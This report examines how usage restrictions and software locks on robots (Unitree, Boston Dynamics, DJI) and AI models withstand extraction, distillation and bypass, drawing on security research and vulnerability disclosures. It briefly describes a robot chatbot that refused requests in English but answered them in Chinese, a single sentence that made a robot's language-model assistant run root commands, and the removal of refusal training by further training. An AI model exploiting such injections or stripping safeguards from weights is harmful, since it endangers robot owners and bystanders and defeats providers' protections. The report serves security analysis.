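# How well usage restrictions and software locks on commercial robots and AI models withstand extraction

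## What do makers of robots and AI models restrict, and where is each rule enforced?

Makers of commercial robots and AI models usually limit what customers can do with their products. Software may stop a drone from climbing above a set height. A customer who leases a walking robot may have to promise not to open it, and a firm that pays for access to a language model usually agrees not to train a rival model on its answers. Some makers set these limits to comply with safety law, some to charge more for a fuller version of the same machine, and others to keep a design from competitors or prevent a robot from being armed.

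A usage restriction is a limit that the maker sets on what a buyer or user may do with a product, whether or not anything technical enforces it. A software lock is code or cryptography that makes the restricted use fail unless the maker permits it.

The American company Boston Dynamics makes Spot, a four-legged robot. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025) bar customers from using Spot "as a weapon, or to enable any weapon". A lessee who bolts a gun to the robot breaks the contract, but the clause does not stop the robot from working. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, has instead enforced height limits with a software lock. According to its developer documentation, a drone that enters a height-limit zone descends automatically to the permitted height after a countdown. The pilot can still steer sideways around obstacles but cannot use the throttle.

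A usage restriction can outlast its software lock, so an owner who defeats the lock may still be in breach of a contract or a law. A restriction with no lock works only as long as people follow it or a court makes them.

### Two kinds of extraction

Extraction means obtaining what a lock protects. One way is to open the device's case, or get in over a network, and make an exact copy of a secret key, the maker's software or a stored AI model.

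The other way is to rebuild the protected thing from a system's outputs, without seeing inside it. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research institute, covers this method for AI models. An attacker sends a model thousands of queries and trains an imitation on the questions and answers, at a fraction of the original cost. RAND rates the difficulty as low to moderate where the provider has no access controls or query limits. The difficulty is higher, though the attack remains feasible, for models with complex outputs, such as the control policies that move a robot. The imitation may be close to the original in some abilities and far off in others. An attacker can also use it to look for weaknesses before turning to the original.

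Many people bypass a lock without extracting anything. If a phone app performs the check, a modified version can leave it out. Seyfferth (2026), in *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*, reported on a pirated copy of DJI's flight app that lets drones take off in restricted zones and can switch off remote identification, the signal authorities use to tell whose drone is in the air. Bypass and extraction often work together, since a key extracted from one device may be what a bypass needs on all the others.

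### An attacker who owns the machine

Most computer security assumes that a machine's owner and its defender want the same thing. A bank guards its own servers against strangers, who have to come in over the network. They leave traces in the logs, and the bank can cut them off once it notices them.

With a lock on a device, the owner is the attacker. The maker has sold the machine to the very person whom the lock has to stop, and that person can work on it for years. They can unplug it from the internet, so that the maker never learns of the failed attempts, and they can refuse any update that would close a hole. They can wire instruments to the chips. If an experiment ruins one unit, they can buy another. (A lease changes this a little. Boston Dynamics keeps title to the robots it leases and may inspect them on ten days' written notice, which is a hold that a seller lacks.)

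A device has to carry whatever it needs for its own work. A robot that runs encrypted software must decrypt it, so the key is somewhere inside the robot. The maker can make the key hard to reach but cannot leave it out. If the robot instead fetches the key from a server at every start, the key is still in its memory while it runs, and the robot can no longer start without a connection.

A maker can enforce its rules more easily on a service that runs on its own computers. The customer sends a request and gets an answer, while the key, the code and the model stay on those computers. The maker sees every request and can refuse it, slow it down or close the account. But the maker cannot take back the answers, which customers can use to rebuild a model.

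### The parts of a lock

A robot runs on firmware, the software its maker installs to operate the hardware, which includes reading the sensors, driving the joints and receiving signals from the remote control. Many software locks are a few lines of firmware that check whether the robot is permitted to do what is requested, such as accept outside programs, and refuse if it is not.

Larger robots run an operating system such as Linux, which reserves some powers for an administrator. Someone with root access has all of those powers and can read nearly every file, stop a program and replace it with an altered one. An owner with root access can therefore disable any lock that is an ordinary program on that system, so people who want to unlock a robot tend to try for root access first.

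Makers encrypt firmware to keep owners from studying the code for mistakes. They scramble it with an encryption key, a long secret number, so that only a device holding the right key can read it.

A signed update lets a device check that the file came from its maker and has not been altered. The maker keeps a private key secret and puts the matching public key in every device. Before releasing an update, the maker computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs that fingerprint with the private key. The device uses the public key to check that the signature and file match, and installs the update only if they do.

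An owner who reads the public signing key out of a robot gains almost nothing, because that key can check signatures but not make them. A decryption key, however, must stay secret even though the robot has to store it. If the maker puts the same decryption key in every unit of a product (a fleet-wide key), an attacker who reads it from one unit exposes them all.

Signed updates protect the normal route for installing software, but an owner with a soldering iron can bypass it by writing directly to the memory chip. Secure boot keeps unsigned software installed this way from running. At power-on, the processor runs a small, unchangeable program that the chip's manufacturer built into the silicon. This program checks the signature on the next piece of software before starting it, that piece checks the one after, and so on up to the robot's applications. Secure boot doesn't check signed software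 for errors, so an attacker may still exploit a flaw in a genuine program after start-up. If the flaw is in the built-in program itself, no update can fix it on units already sold.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of the processor that runs code and holds data apart from the main operating system. Even a user with root access should be unable to read what is inside, though an attacker who physically has the chip may find a way. A maker can keep a decryption key in the TEE and let the rest of the system request decryption without giving it the key. Some TEEs can also issue a signed statement of which code they are running, and a server can require that statement before it sends a secret.

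A trained AI model is essentially a large file of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it by training it further. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an API, the interface through which customers send requests and receive answers. It can also ship the model inside a phone or a robot, or release it as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

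Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines distillation as "training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one". Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, considers distillation legitimate when a laboratory uses it to make smaller, cheaper versions of its own models, but objects when competitors use it on Claude. Distillers particularly value the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, because it contains the steps as well as the result.

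### What robot makers restrict

Some restrictions are price tiers. Unitree, a Chinese maker of legged and humanoid robots, sells its G1 humanoid from $13,500 but offers "secondary development", meaning the buyer's own programming, only on the EDU version. Yet Unitree lists the same eight-core processor, depth camera and laser scanner for both versions. The EDU version also has stronger knees and can have hands, which no software change could add to the basic G1.

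Boston Dynamics charges separately for control of Spot's individual joints, under what it calls a research licence for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a machine learns by trial and reward. Buyers must acknowledge that such programming may make the robot behave in ways its documentation does not cover. Safety and revenue are both reasons for the restriction, and an outsider can hardly tell how much each matters. The company also sells two software functions by subscription, one that schedules Spot's work around the weather and one that inspects equipment with a vision-language model.

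DJI limits the height of its Mini 4 Pro drone because European rules for C0, the lightest class of drone, require the manufacturer to cap it at 120 metres above the take-off point. DJI let people who had bought the drone before 2024 apply for a limit of 500 metres. The owner peeled off the class label, uploaded a photograph showing the serial number, and received the higher limit through the flight app, though flying that high still required permission from the national aviation authority. So the drone was already capable of reaching 500 metres; the limit was a setting in its software, and DJI's server issued the permission to change it. A bug in a firmware update had accidentally lifted the limit on 28 September 2023, and DJI set 26 October as the date for restoring it.

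A DJI developer guide describes a comparable arrangement in China, where users of third-party apps had to activate the app and link the drone to a DJI account. Otherwise, the camera picture disappeared and the drone could not leave a zone 100 metres across and 30 metres high. DJI has also kept drones out of zones around airports and other sensitive sites, though owners could unlock some of these zones themselves with a DJI-verified account, according to DJI's *Airport GEO Zones*. In November 2025, DJI (2025) announced that its remaining no-fly zones would become warning zones.

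Manufacturers restrict repairs mostly through written terms. Lessees of Spot agree that only Boston Dynamics or an affiliate it has approved will carry out repairs. Unitree prohibits "unauthorized disassembly, modification and informal maintenance" of its robot dogs, and under its *Terms & Policies* an owner who opens the shell without permission loses the warranty. A manufacturer can also enforce this kind of rule in the machine itself by cryptographically pairing each part with it, so that a replacement from elsewhere does not work until the manufacturer approves it.

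Remote disabling is rarer in the published terms, but Boston Dynamics has something close to it. Perry, a spokesperson for the company, said in a 2020 NDTV report that if a buyer violates the conditions, Boston Dynamics can void the warranty, refuse repairs and decline to renew the robot's licence, and that a robot without a renewed licence eventually deactivates. The company can withhold renewal without going to court or visiting the robot, but it has to find out about the violation, and the robot's licence check has to stay intact.

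Robot makers' rules on weapons differ. Boston Dynamics bans any use of Spot as a weapon and has joined other robot makers in a pledge against arming such machines. It does not refuse customers just because they are military, and in *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* it commits to working with police departments and military agencies on public safety. Buyers of Unitree's robot dogs promise not to use them for weapons of mass destruction, for terrorism or for "any other military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests". This wording does not specify which country's security it covers or which military purposes are allowed. For the G1, Unitree only asks users to "kindly" refrain from dangerous modifications.

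When a rule exists only in a contract, the maker has to rely on penalties instead of a lock. Under the Spot lease, Boston Dynamics may declare a default if it has "credible information" that a customer intends to circumvent a material term. It may then cancel the lease, demand the remaining rent and repossess the robot. The lease normally caps damages at the last twelve months' payments, but the cap does not apply to reverse engineering, forbidden uses or breaches of the software licence.

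### What AI companies restrict

The ban on training competing models is the restriction that matters most for copying. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use their access "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without express approval. They also forbid reverse engineering or duplicating the service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual ChatGPT users to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" or to extract output automatically. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which apply to companies, prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks", while a separate OpenAI services agreement allows for a "Permitted Exception" to the ban on competing models.

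Under these terms, both companies assign ownership of the outputs to the customer but forbid the customer to train a competing model on them. The restriction binds only people who accepted the terms. If someone who hasn't accepted them finds the same text on a public website, the provider would need some other legal ground to act against that person.

Anthropic also limits use of its services to supported regions. It offers no commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. Anthropic checks eligibility when someone opens or uses an account, and the check depends on how well it can identify the customer. It reserves the right to ask for information that verifies a customer's identity and use.

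Usage policies, which list the purposes for which customers may not use a model, are enforced through the contract, on the provider's server, and in the model's weights. On the server, filters can block a request and staff can suspend an account, though OpenAI lets users appeal. In the weights, enforcement comes from training the model to refuse certain requests. An exact copy of the weights keeps this training, but whoever holds the copy can try to remove it with further training. Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a rival chooses which outputs to train on and can leave out the refusals.

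Some providers keep the model's reasoning trace on the server and send the customer only the final answer or a summary. This denies distillers their best material, or at least makes it harder to obtain. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

Developers can encrypt the file of a model that ships inside an app or device, and the software then decrypts it when it runs. This stops someone who only copies the file. But the processor needs unencrypted weights, so they are exposed in memory on a machine the user owns unless a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects them.

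Publishers of open-weight models have the fewest ways to enforce restrictions. Their licences can forbid certain uses or require large companies to get a separate agreement. Once downloaded, the model runs without the publisher's servers, so the only remaining protections are the licence and whatever resistance the publisher has managed to train into the weights.

### Restrictions and enforcement points

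Makers can enforce a restriction on the device, on their own server, in the model's weights, or only by contract. This enforcement point largely determines what an attacker has to do. Owners can alter a device to get around a check that runs on it. To get around a check on the server, an attacker may use false accounts or try to rebuild the model from its answers. Further training can undo restrictions that were trained into the weights. Breaking a restriction that exists only in a contract requires no technical attack.

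| Restriction | Maker | Main purpose | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's own programming only on one version | Unitree (G1) | Price tiers | Device |
| Joint-level control under a paid licence | Boston Dynamics (Spot) | Safety, revenue | Contract and device |
| Height limit of 120 m | DJI (Mini 4 Pro) | European product rules | Device; server for exemptions |
| No flight in certain zones (mostly warnings now) | DJI | Keeping drones from sensitive sites | Device and app; server for unlocking |
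| Reduced flight until activation, in China | DJI | Keeping the drone in sight, tying it to an account | Device and server |
| Repairs only by the maker or with its permission | Boston Dynamics, Unitree | Safety, control of servicing | Contract and warranty |
| Deactivation when a licence lapses | Boston Dynamics | Sanction for breach | Device, with renewal by the maker |
| No use as a weapon | Boston Dynamics | Preventing harm, reputation | Contract |
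| No training of rival models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Commercial lead | Contract; monitoring on the server |
| Excluded countries | Anthropic | National security | Server (account checks) |
| Usage policies | Anthropic, OpenAI | Preventing harm | Contract, server and weights |
| Hidden reasoning traces | Some model providers | Hindering distillation | Server |
| Encrypted model files | App and device developers | Keeping the model from being copied | Device |
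| Licence terms on open weights | Publishers of open-weight models | Limiting harmful or commercial use | Contract |

Several rows list more than one enforcement point, but a restriction is only as strong as the point that is easiest to avoid. An owner who changes the height setting in the drone gets around the limit no matter how secure DJI's server is.

### What it means for a lock to hold

Someone with enough money and patience can open nearly any device, so asking five narrower questions is more useful than asking whether a lock is unbreakable.

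- How much does the first break cost, in equipment and in skilled time?
- How much does it cost to repeat the break on another unit?
- What share of units does it affect: one firmware version, one hardware revision, or every unit?
- How long does the maker need to repair it, counting until the repair reaches the units in use?
- How much of the protected ability does the attacker obtain?

A lock can resist extraction well by one measure and poorly by another. It may take a laboratory a year to open the first time, after which it can be opened everywhere else in an afternoon. Repair time depends on who controls the update. A provider can fix its own server, but a device's owner can decline an update that would close a flaw they want to keep. How much of the original's capability is recovered hardly matters as a separate question for a disabled feature, which either works after the break or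 does not, but it is the main question for a rebuilt model. A single percentage can mislead there, because the copy may match the original in writing code and fall well short at other tasks.

The difference between the effort needed to break a lock the first time and the effort needed to repeat the break deserves the most attention. All units of a design run the same code, so they share the same flaws. A break found on one unit that works on every unit of the same design is called a class break. A fleet-wide key is the clearest example, because once one person has read it out with expensive instruments, everyone else needs only a copy of the key.

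A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let F be the cost of the first break and c the cost of each repeat, counting the first unit too. The average cost over n units is

(F + nc) / n = F/n + c.

If the first cost F were $50,000 and the cost per unit c were $20 (both invented figures), the average cost of opening the lock on a single unit would be $50,020, more than most robots are worth. The average would fall to $520 over 100 units and $25 over 10,000. As the number of units grows, the average approaches c. A maker who says that a lock took experts months to open is describing F, but the security of a popular product depends mostly on c.

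If unlocking is worth v dollars to each owner, the same formula shows that owners as a group gain from an attack once n exceeds F/(v − c). With v = $200, that is 50,000/180, or 278 units. A consumer drone easily passes that number, but a rare industrial machine may never reach it.

A maker can raise an attacker's average cost per unit by giving each unit its own key. If reading out each key takes $2,000 of laboratory work, the average over 10,000 units rises from $25 to $2,005, even though the first break is no harder than before. Patches also help if they reach the units. If they force attackers to go through the whole process ten times for every unit, the average rises from $25 to $250. Individual keys raise the average much more than frequent patches in this example, but the figures are made up, and a real product could reverse the order.

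When someone rebuilds a model by training a copy on its answers, the fixed cost F covers the accounts, the queries and the training, and may run to millions of dollars. Account bans and query limits can raise F, but the finished copy is a file, so c, the cost of passing on each further copy, stays near zero.

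## How were the locks on Unitree's robots opened?

Unitree is the best documented case of a robot maker losing control of its locks. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, said researchers study Unitree's robots because they can obtain and afford them. The number of findings therefore depends partly on how many people have looked, which makes it a poor basis for ranking Unitree against makers whose robots few outsiders own.

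### What Unitree sells locked

Unitree's product page lists three versions of the Go1 robot dog: Air, Pro and Edu. The company splits its G1 humanoid in a similar way and allows buyers to program only the EDU version.

Unitree separated the versions of its robot dogs by access to the software development kit (SDK), a library of code that lets a programmer's own software command the robot. Unitree supplied the Go1's SDK only as machine code and maintained that the kit worked only with the Edu version, according to Hackaday's *Robodog Goes Free Thanks To Unofficial SDK* (2023). It kept this division in the next model, the Go2. In *Can not run example code*, a post on the forum of the robot dealer MYBOTSHOP, Emiske asked why Unitree's example program would not run on a newly bought Go2 Pro and was told that the Pro is not programmable.

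Unitree also disabled some advanced movements on consumer humanoids such as the G1 AIR. The motors and joints were capable of these movements, so only software blocked them.

### From a sealed robot to a changed decision

An owner who wants to unlock a disabled feature usually starts by getting a copy of the firmware from an update file, the memory chip, or a service port that the maker left on the circuit board. If the copy is encrypted, the owner also has to find the key inside the robot.

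Decryption yields machine code, which the maker may have obfuscated, or rewritten to do the same work but be much harder to follow. One strong method translates the program into instructions for an invented processor and adds a small interpreter, or virtual machine, to run them. Ordinary analysis tools then show only the interpreter, so the owner has to work out the invented instructions before understanding the program.

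With root access, the owner can watch the programs run and replace them. The owner then has to find the code that controls whether the feature is allowed. It might check whether the robot's model name is on a list and refuse if it isn't. The owner patches the program, often by changing only a few bytes, so that it allows the feature either way. Secure boot may reject the patched program and the next update may overwrite it, so a lasting unlock has to deal with both.

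### The Go1 kit

The developers who unlocked the Go1 rewrote the software that connects to the robot and left its firmware unchanged. They spent months reverse engineering Unitree's libraries, according to the description of their replacement, *free dog sdk*.

Owners of the cheaper versions could already send high-level commands, such as walk or turn. The lock covered low-level commands, which set the exact position or turning force of each joint. It relied on what the developers who bypassed it call an encrypted CRC. A CRC (cyclic redundancy check) is a short number that a sender computes from a message so that the receiver can tell whether the message arrived intact. Anyone can compute an ordinary CRC, but encrypting it apparently made it work like a password, because only software that could perform the encryption could produce a number the robot would accept. The forum post *Low Level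 hacked support for non EDU Unitree go1 dogs* announced that the developers had bypassed the lock on the Air, Pro and Max, ending what it described as an artificial "pay for play limitation".

By June 2023, when Hackaday reported on the kit, an owner needed only a short Python script to move a single leg of a cheap Go1. This was a class break, because opening the first robot took months of work but owners of the others could download the result for free. Unitree's original kit had combined a price tier with protection for the robot and the people near it. The developers reproduced only the commands and none of the safety features, according to a warning in a later copy of *free dog sdk*.

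Commenters under Hackaday's report later said they had opened the Go2 Air and Pro to EDU commands too. Their claim is weak evidence because they were advertising their own tool, but *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) independently supports part of it. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, began his work on a Go2 with a jailbreak (an unofficial unlocking tool) from RoboVerse, a community of Unitree owners and developers.

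### Two layers of encryption on the G1

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes taking a G1 apart and extracting its complete file system. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) is shorter and concentrates on the attacks. The configuration files for the programs that run the robot had two layers of a home-made encryption scheme, which the team labelled FMX.

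Unitree encrypted the outer layer with Blowfish, a published cipher, using a 128-bit key. Such a key is too long to guess by trying every possibility, but Unitree had stored it in the program that supervises the robot's 26 background services, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues read it from there. The same key worked on several G1s, so they put its effective strength at zero bits, because someone who knows one robot's key doesn't have to guess the next one's. Unitree had also chosen a mode that encrypts each eight-byte block separately. Identical blocks therefore look identical after encryption, which exposes patterns, and the mode can't detect whether someone has altered the file.

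The inner layer hides the data behind a stream of numbers from a simple generator:

Xₙ₊₁ = (aXₙ + b) mod 2³²

Each number determines the next, so the first, called the seed, determines the whole stream. The robot combines the top eight bits of each number with one byte of the file. The team identified the constants a and b but only partly understood how the robot derives the seed from its own identifiers. There are only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible seeds, which a computer could try in about 72 minutes at an assumed million tries a second. The team called such a search feasible but did not complete it, so it had opened the outer layer fully and the inner one only partly. Mayoral-Vilches's longer report describes decrypting configuration offline, which suggests a more complete break than the joint account supports.

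The study found a fleet-wide key in a current humanoid, even though the team considered the robot's security design the most mature it had seen in commercial robotics. However, reading configuration files does not unlock a movement.

Alias Robotics sells robot security, and the joint paper recommends the kind of AI security tool that the company develops, which is a reason to separate the paper's measurements from its warnings. The paper's summary table also contradicts its text. The table has a tick for the G1 under "No Hardcoded Secrets", but the text describes the fixed file-encryption key and a second fixed key for Bluetooth. The text is more reliable here, because another laboratory found the same Bluetooth key in Unitree's app.

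Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, the other two researchers on the paper, had discovered that the Bluetooth key let a nearby attacker run commands on the robots. Unitree's robots use Bluetooth during set-up to receive the name and password of the owner's Wi-Fi network. According to IEEE Spectrum, the Go2 and B2 dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids accepted any device that could encrypt one fixed word with the shared key. They then inserted the network name and password into a command and ran it with root access, so an attacker could hide instructions in either field. An infected robot could do the same to others within range, so the researchers called the flaw wormable.

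### Ten flaws in the Go2

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, examined the Go2 from its radio links to its circuit board. The researchers, from Shandong University and the City University of Hong Kong, recorded Bluetooth traffic, took the phone app apart, tested Unitree's cloud service and probed the hardware. They counted ten flaws in three layers:

- **Wireless set-up and connections.** The app contained the shared Bluetooth key, and its opening handshake was the same for every robot. Anyone with the key could decrypt the owner's Wi-Fi password. The app accepted any server's certificate as genuine, and the robot allowed remote login with the same default password on every unit.
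- **Core software.** The robot's chat function refused improper requests in English but answered them in Chinese. A relay inside the phone app passed on commands from any other app on the phone. The cloud service registered a robot to whoever claimed it first, and an attacker could also replay a request that removed the rightful owner.
- **Expansion ports.** Through a USB connection, anyone could copy the entire firmware and write an altered version back.

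The key in the Go2's app is byte-for-byte identical to the Bluetooth key that a separate team, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, reported for the G1. The same key protected a whole product range, and anyone could get it from a free app without buying a robot.

The USB port matters most for an owner because it required no login, and the Go2 had no secure boot to reject altered firmware. An owner with a USB cable could copy the software, study it, change it and put it back. Those are most of the steps needed to unlock a feature, though the study did not include unlocking one.

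### Restoring the G1 AIR's movements

In December 2025, the researchers Qu, Xu and Xiao presented *Skynet Starter Kit* at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large annual hacker meeting in Germany. They explained how they had restored movements that Unitree had deliberately disabled on consumer models such as the G1 AIR.

Researchers inspected the hardware, extracted the firmware and found that Unitree had protected important programs with its own virtual-machine obfuscation. After undoing the obfuscation, they could trace the robot's control logic to its decision points. They patched those points, and the robot performed the forbidden movements.

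Obfuscation had slowed the work, but the check still ran on a computer in the owner's possession. Unitree could have made the first break harder by obfuscating more heavily. To prevent the last step, it would have needed to make the robot reject altered programs or leave the movements out of the AIR's software altogether. The second option is stronger, but it requires the maker to maintain separate software for each version.

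The demonstration is strong evidence that a skilled team can open the locks, but weaker evidence that ordinary owners can, since they would need a packaged tool like the Go1 kit.

In the same talk, Qu and colleagues described attacks on other people's robots. A single spoken or written sentence could make the G1's built-in language-model assistant run commands with root access. A flaw in Unitree's cloud management service let an attacker extend the takeover to any G1 connected to the internet.

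### Programs from outside the Go2

Laflamme and a colleague, Ruikai, received their Go2 on 24 October 2025 and found a serious flaw within two days. The programs inside the robot exchange data through a messaging system called DDS. On firmware V1.1.7, any device on the same network could join this system without logging in. One type of message carried a small program, which the robot ran with root access.

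On 30 October, Unitree asked Laflamme and Ruikai to repeat the attack on V1.1.11. It failed because the newer firmware blocked the messages it relied on. That day, they found another way to reach the same vulnerable code, which Unitree had left unchanged. The Go2's phone app lets users build routines from ready-made blocks and stores them in a database on the phone. Laflamme and Ruikai altered a stored routine, and the robot ran their program when someone pressed a button on its controller.

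The message route stayed open on the EDU version of V1.1.11. Laflamme expects that Unitree will probably leave it open there, because EDU customers pay for the ability to run outside programs. Blocking those programs on the AIR protects the owner from strangers but also removes a way to program the robot. The change both improves security and preserves a difference between the price tiers, so outsiders can't easily tell which Unitree intended.

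On 24 October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another way to run commands on the Go2. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) The flaw affects versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 and was listed with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and no known attacks.

### Updates that anyone could write

In February 2026, Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) published a flaw that Makris had found in Unitree's update files. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), Unitree encrypts each file with a key computed from a number in the file and constants in the robot's update program. Anyone who extracts the constants from one robot can compute the key for every update. Unitree used two sets of constants, depending on the robot's generation.

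Unitree's larger mistake was to encrypt its updates without signing them. Its cipher is symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts a file, so an owner can unpack an update, change it and repack it. The file contains a fingerprint, but anyone can compute a new one to match the changed contents. Without a signature, the robot can't distinguish Unitree's firmware from a hobbyist's.

The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products on sale on 26 February 2026, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. No publicly documented method existed for putting such a file on a robot without its owner's knowledge. Owners unlocking their own robots don't need one, so the flaw is more directly useful to them than to strangers.

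### A cloud service that gave out keys

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU and published two more attacks on 27 August 2026. One targeted a design that should have avoided the problem with fleet-wide keys. As Paganini (2026) describes in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, the robot sent its key, in encrypted form, to any Bluetooth device that requested it. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, so the phone app sent it there and received the usable key in return.

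The cloud service checked that the request came from a logged-in Unitree account, which anyone could open for free, but not that the account belonged to the robot's owner. A stranger could therefore stand near a G1, collect its encrypted key and have Unitree decrypt it.

Giving each robot a separate key makes each additional robot harder to unlock only if each key is hard to obtain. Here, an attacker could get another key with one more request. The same mistake in the cloud service worked for every key, so the result was still a class break.

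With the key, Laflamme could reach the robot's Wi-Fi settings. He sent input there that was too long for the memory the program had reserved, which let him run a command with root access on the computer that controls movement. He showed that one G1 could attack another this way, but tested it on only two robots in one room.

The other attack required access to the robot's network. It exploited the robot's chat service, which could save an uploaded file in a folder of trusted programs. The attack also relied on a fixed key that any program on the robot could read, according to *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency.

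### Unitree's repairs

Makris and Finisterre reported the Bluetooth flaw to Unitree in May 2025. Unitree stopped answering them in July, and they disclosed the flaw publicly on 20 September. Nine days later, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would roll them out soon.

Unitree's conduct then improved. It opened a security response centre on 19 November 2025, and Laflamme found the staff prompt and respectful, though overstretched. In 2026 Unitree paid him a bounty for the G1 flaws. But AHA! still gave Unitree no warning of the update flaw, citing the company's past hostility, even though the centre had been open for three months.

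| Flaw | When Unitree or the public learned of it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth set-up, several models | Unitree in May 2025, public on 20 September 2025 | Mostly complete on 29 September 2025, according to Unitree |
| Go2, programs in network messages | Unitree on 30 October 2025 | Already blocked on the AIR in V1.1.11; likely to stay open on the EDU |
| Go2, altered routines in the phone app | Unitree on 3 November 2025 | V1.1.13, 24 February 2026 |
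| Update encryption, apparently all models | Public on 26 February 2026 | None listed by AHA! or NIST |
| G1 EDU, keys from the cloud service | Found in May 2026 | Ownership check added between 1 July and 6 August 2026 |
| G1 EDU, flaws in the robot's firmware | Public on 27 August 2026 | Version 1.5.5.0, 1 September 2026 |
| Go2, command flaw of October 2026 | Public on 24 October 2026 | None listed by OffSeq |

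Repairing the phone-app flaw took 113 days from when Laflamme and Ruikai sent their evidence. The cloud repair took about two months from the report, according to Paganini. It protected every G1 at once, with nothing for owners to install, because the faulty check was on Unitree's server.

Firmware fixes are harder to confirm. On 28 August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not identify a fixed version for either G1 flaw. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme later pointed to version 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but he had not tested it himself. For the Go2 flaw of October 2026, OffSeq's page includes an AI-generated suggestion to install version 1.1.11.5, but its table lists no fixed version. Unitree had released the higher-numbered V1.1.13 eight months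 earlier, and the page leaves unclear whether that version is safe.

A published repair may also fail to reach a robot. In May 2026, Posch reported in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* that the video maker Benn Jordan had run commands on a Unitree dog through the Wi-Fi password field. This flaw was of the same kind as the Bluetooth one, and the report came more than seven months after Unitree had declared most of its fixes complete. Either the repair had not reached Jordan's robot or it had not covered this case. Jordan also found a flaw that had been in the public catalogue for a year.

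### Owners and strangers

Most of these researchers wanted to know whether a stranger could take over someone's robot. An owner who unlocks a feature mainly risks losing the warranty.

Nevertheless, an owner can use the same flaws to get root access more easily than a stranger can, because the owner is within Bluetooth range, has the account and can plug in a cable. Laflamme and Ruikai started their work by getting root access to their own Go2 this way. They installed V1.1.7 and logged in with UniPwn, the attack code that Makris and Finisterre had released for the Bluetooth flaw.

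Protection against strangers may do nothing to stop an owner. Unitree's ownership check was the right fix for the takeover, but The Hacker News noted that a G1 owner could still use their own account to recover their own robot's key.

But root access alone doesn't unlock a feature. Someone still has to find the check that blocks it and either change the check or fake the input it requires. There is evidence of this last step for the Go1 kit, the G1 AIR movements and, less firmly, the Go2 jailbreak. Laflamme's work on the G1 EDU adds little here, because buyers of that version already have programming access. The takeover studies make it likely that owners of other Unitree models could get root access cheaply. They don't show that every disabled feature would then work, particularly where the cheaper robot lacks the hardware.

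Owners who want to keep their robots unlocked have a reason to refuse updates. Mayoral-Vilches also sees a security reason for owners to break in. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he told IEEE Spectrum. An owner with root access can fix some of the security holes by hand. But an owner who simply stays on V1.1.7 to keep the jailbreak also keeps the Bluetooth flaw, which anyone nearby with the published code can exploit.

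## Did flight limits on drones hold?

DJI has run the longest trial of a software lock on a mass-market robot. In 2013, when consumer drones were new and few rules covered them, it introduced geofencing, in which the drone compares its position with a map of closed areas and does not fly into them. DJI did this voluntarily and kept the blocks for about a decade before it began replacing them with warnings.

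At first, owners could decline the lock. After a DJI Phantom crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, DJI prepared an update that blocked flights over Washington and around more than 10,000 airports. According to Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (2015), most owners would not have to install it, and those who refused would miss only later features. That November, DJI added temporary restrictions, such as over forest fires, and let people with a legitimate reason authorise their own flights in some places (Fortune, 2015).

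Vanian (2017) reported in *DJI Spark Drones Won't Work Without This Crucial Update* that DJI required Spark owners to install an update or their drones would stop working. The same year, DJI barred its drones from flying in most of Iraq and Syria to keep fighters from using them to drop weapons, according to TweakTown.

### How the zones worked

A DJI developer guide lists four kinds of zone. Warning zones and enhanced warning zones only informed the pilot. In an authorization zone, the pilot could lift the block with a verified DJI account. Restricted zones covered places such as airports and military bases. To fly there, the pilot had to apply to DJI for an unlocking licence, and an employee reviewed the request. According to Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS*, a guide for users of mapping software, a pilot could have only one restricted zone open at a time.

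The phone app showed the restricted zones on a map, and the drone also stored them in its own database. The flight controller, the computer that keeps the drone stable, checked the drone's satellite navigation position against this database. A drone inside a restricted zone would not take off. One that reached the edge in flight braked and hovered, and one that entered anyway landed by itself while the pilot could steer only sideways, as Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* describes.

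Each part of this arrangement can fail. An owner can alter the app or the firmware so that the check no longer runs or has no effect, much as researchers did with the disabled movements of Unitree's humanoid. The drone may also have a false position, or none. In an interview summarised by DroneXL (2025), Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, named disabling GPS as one way around the system.

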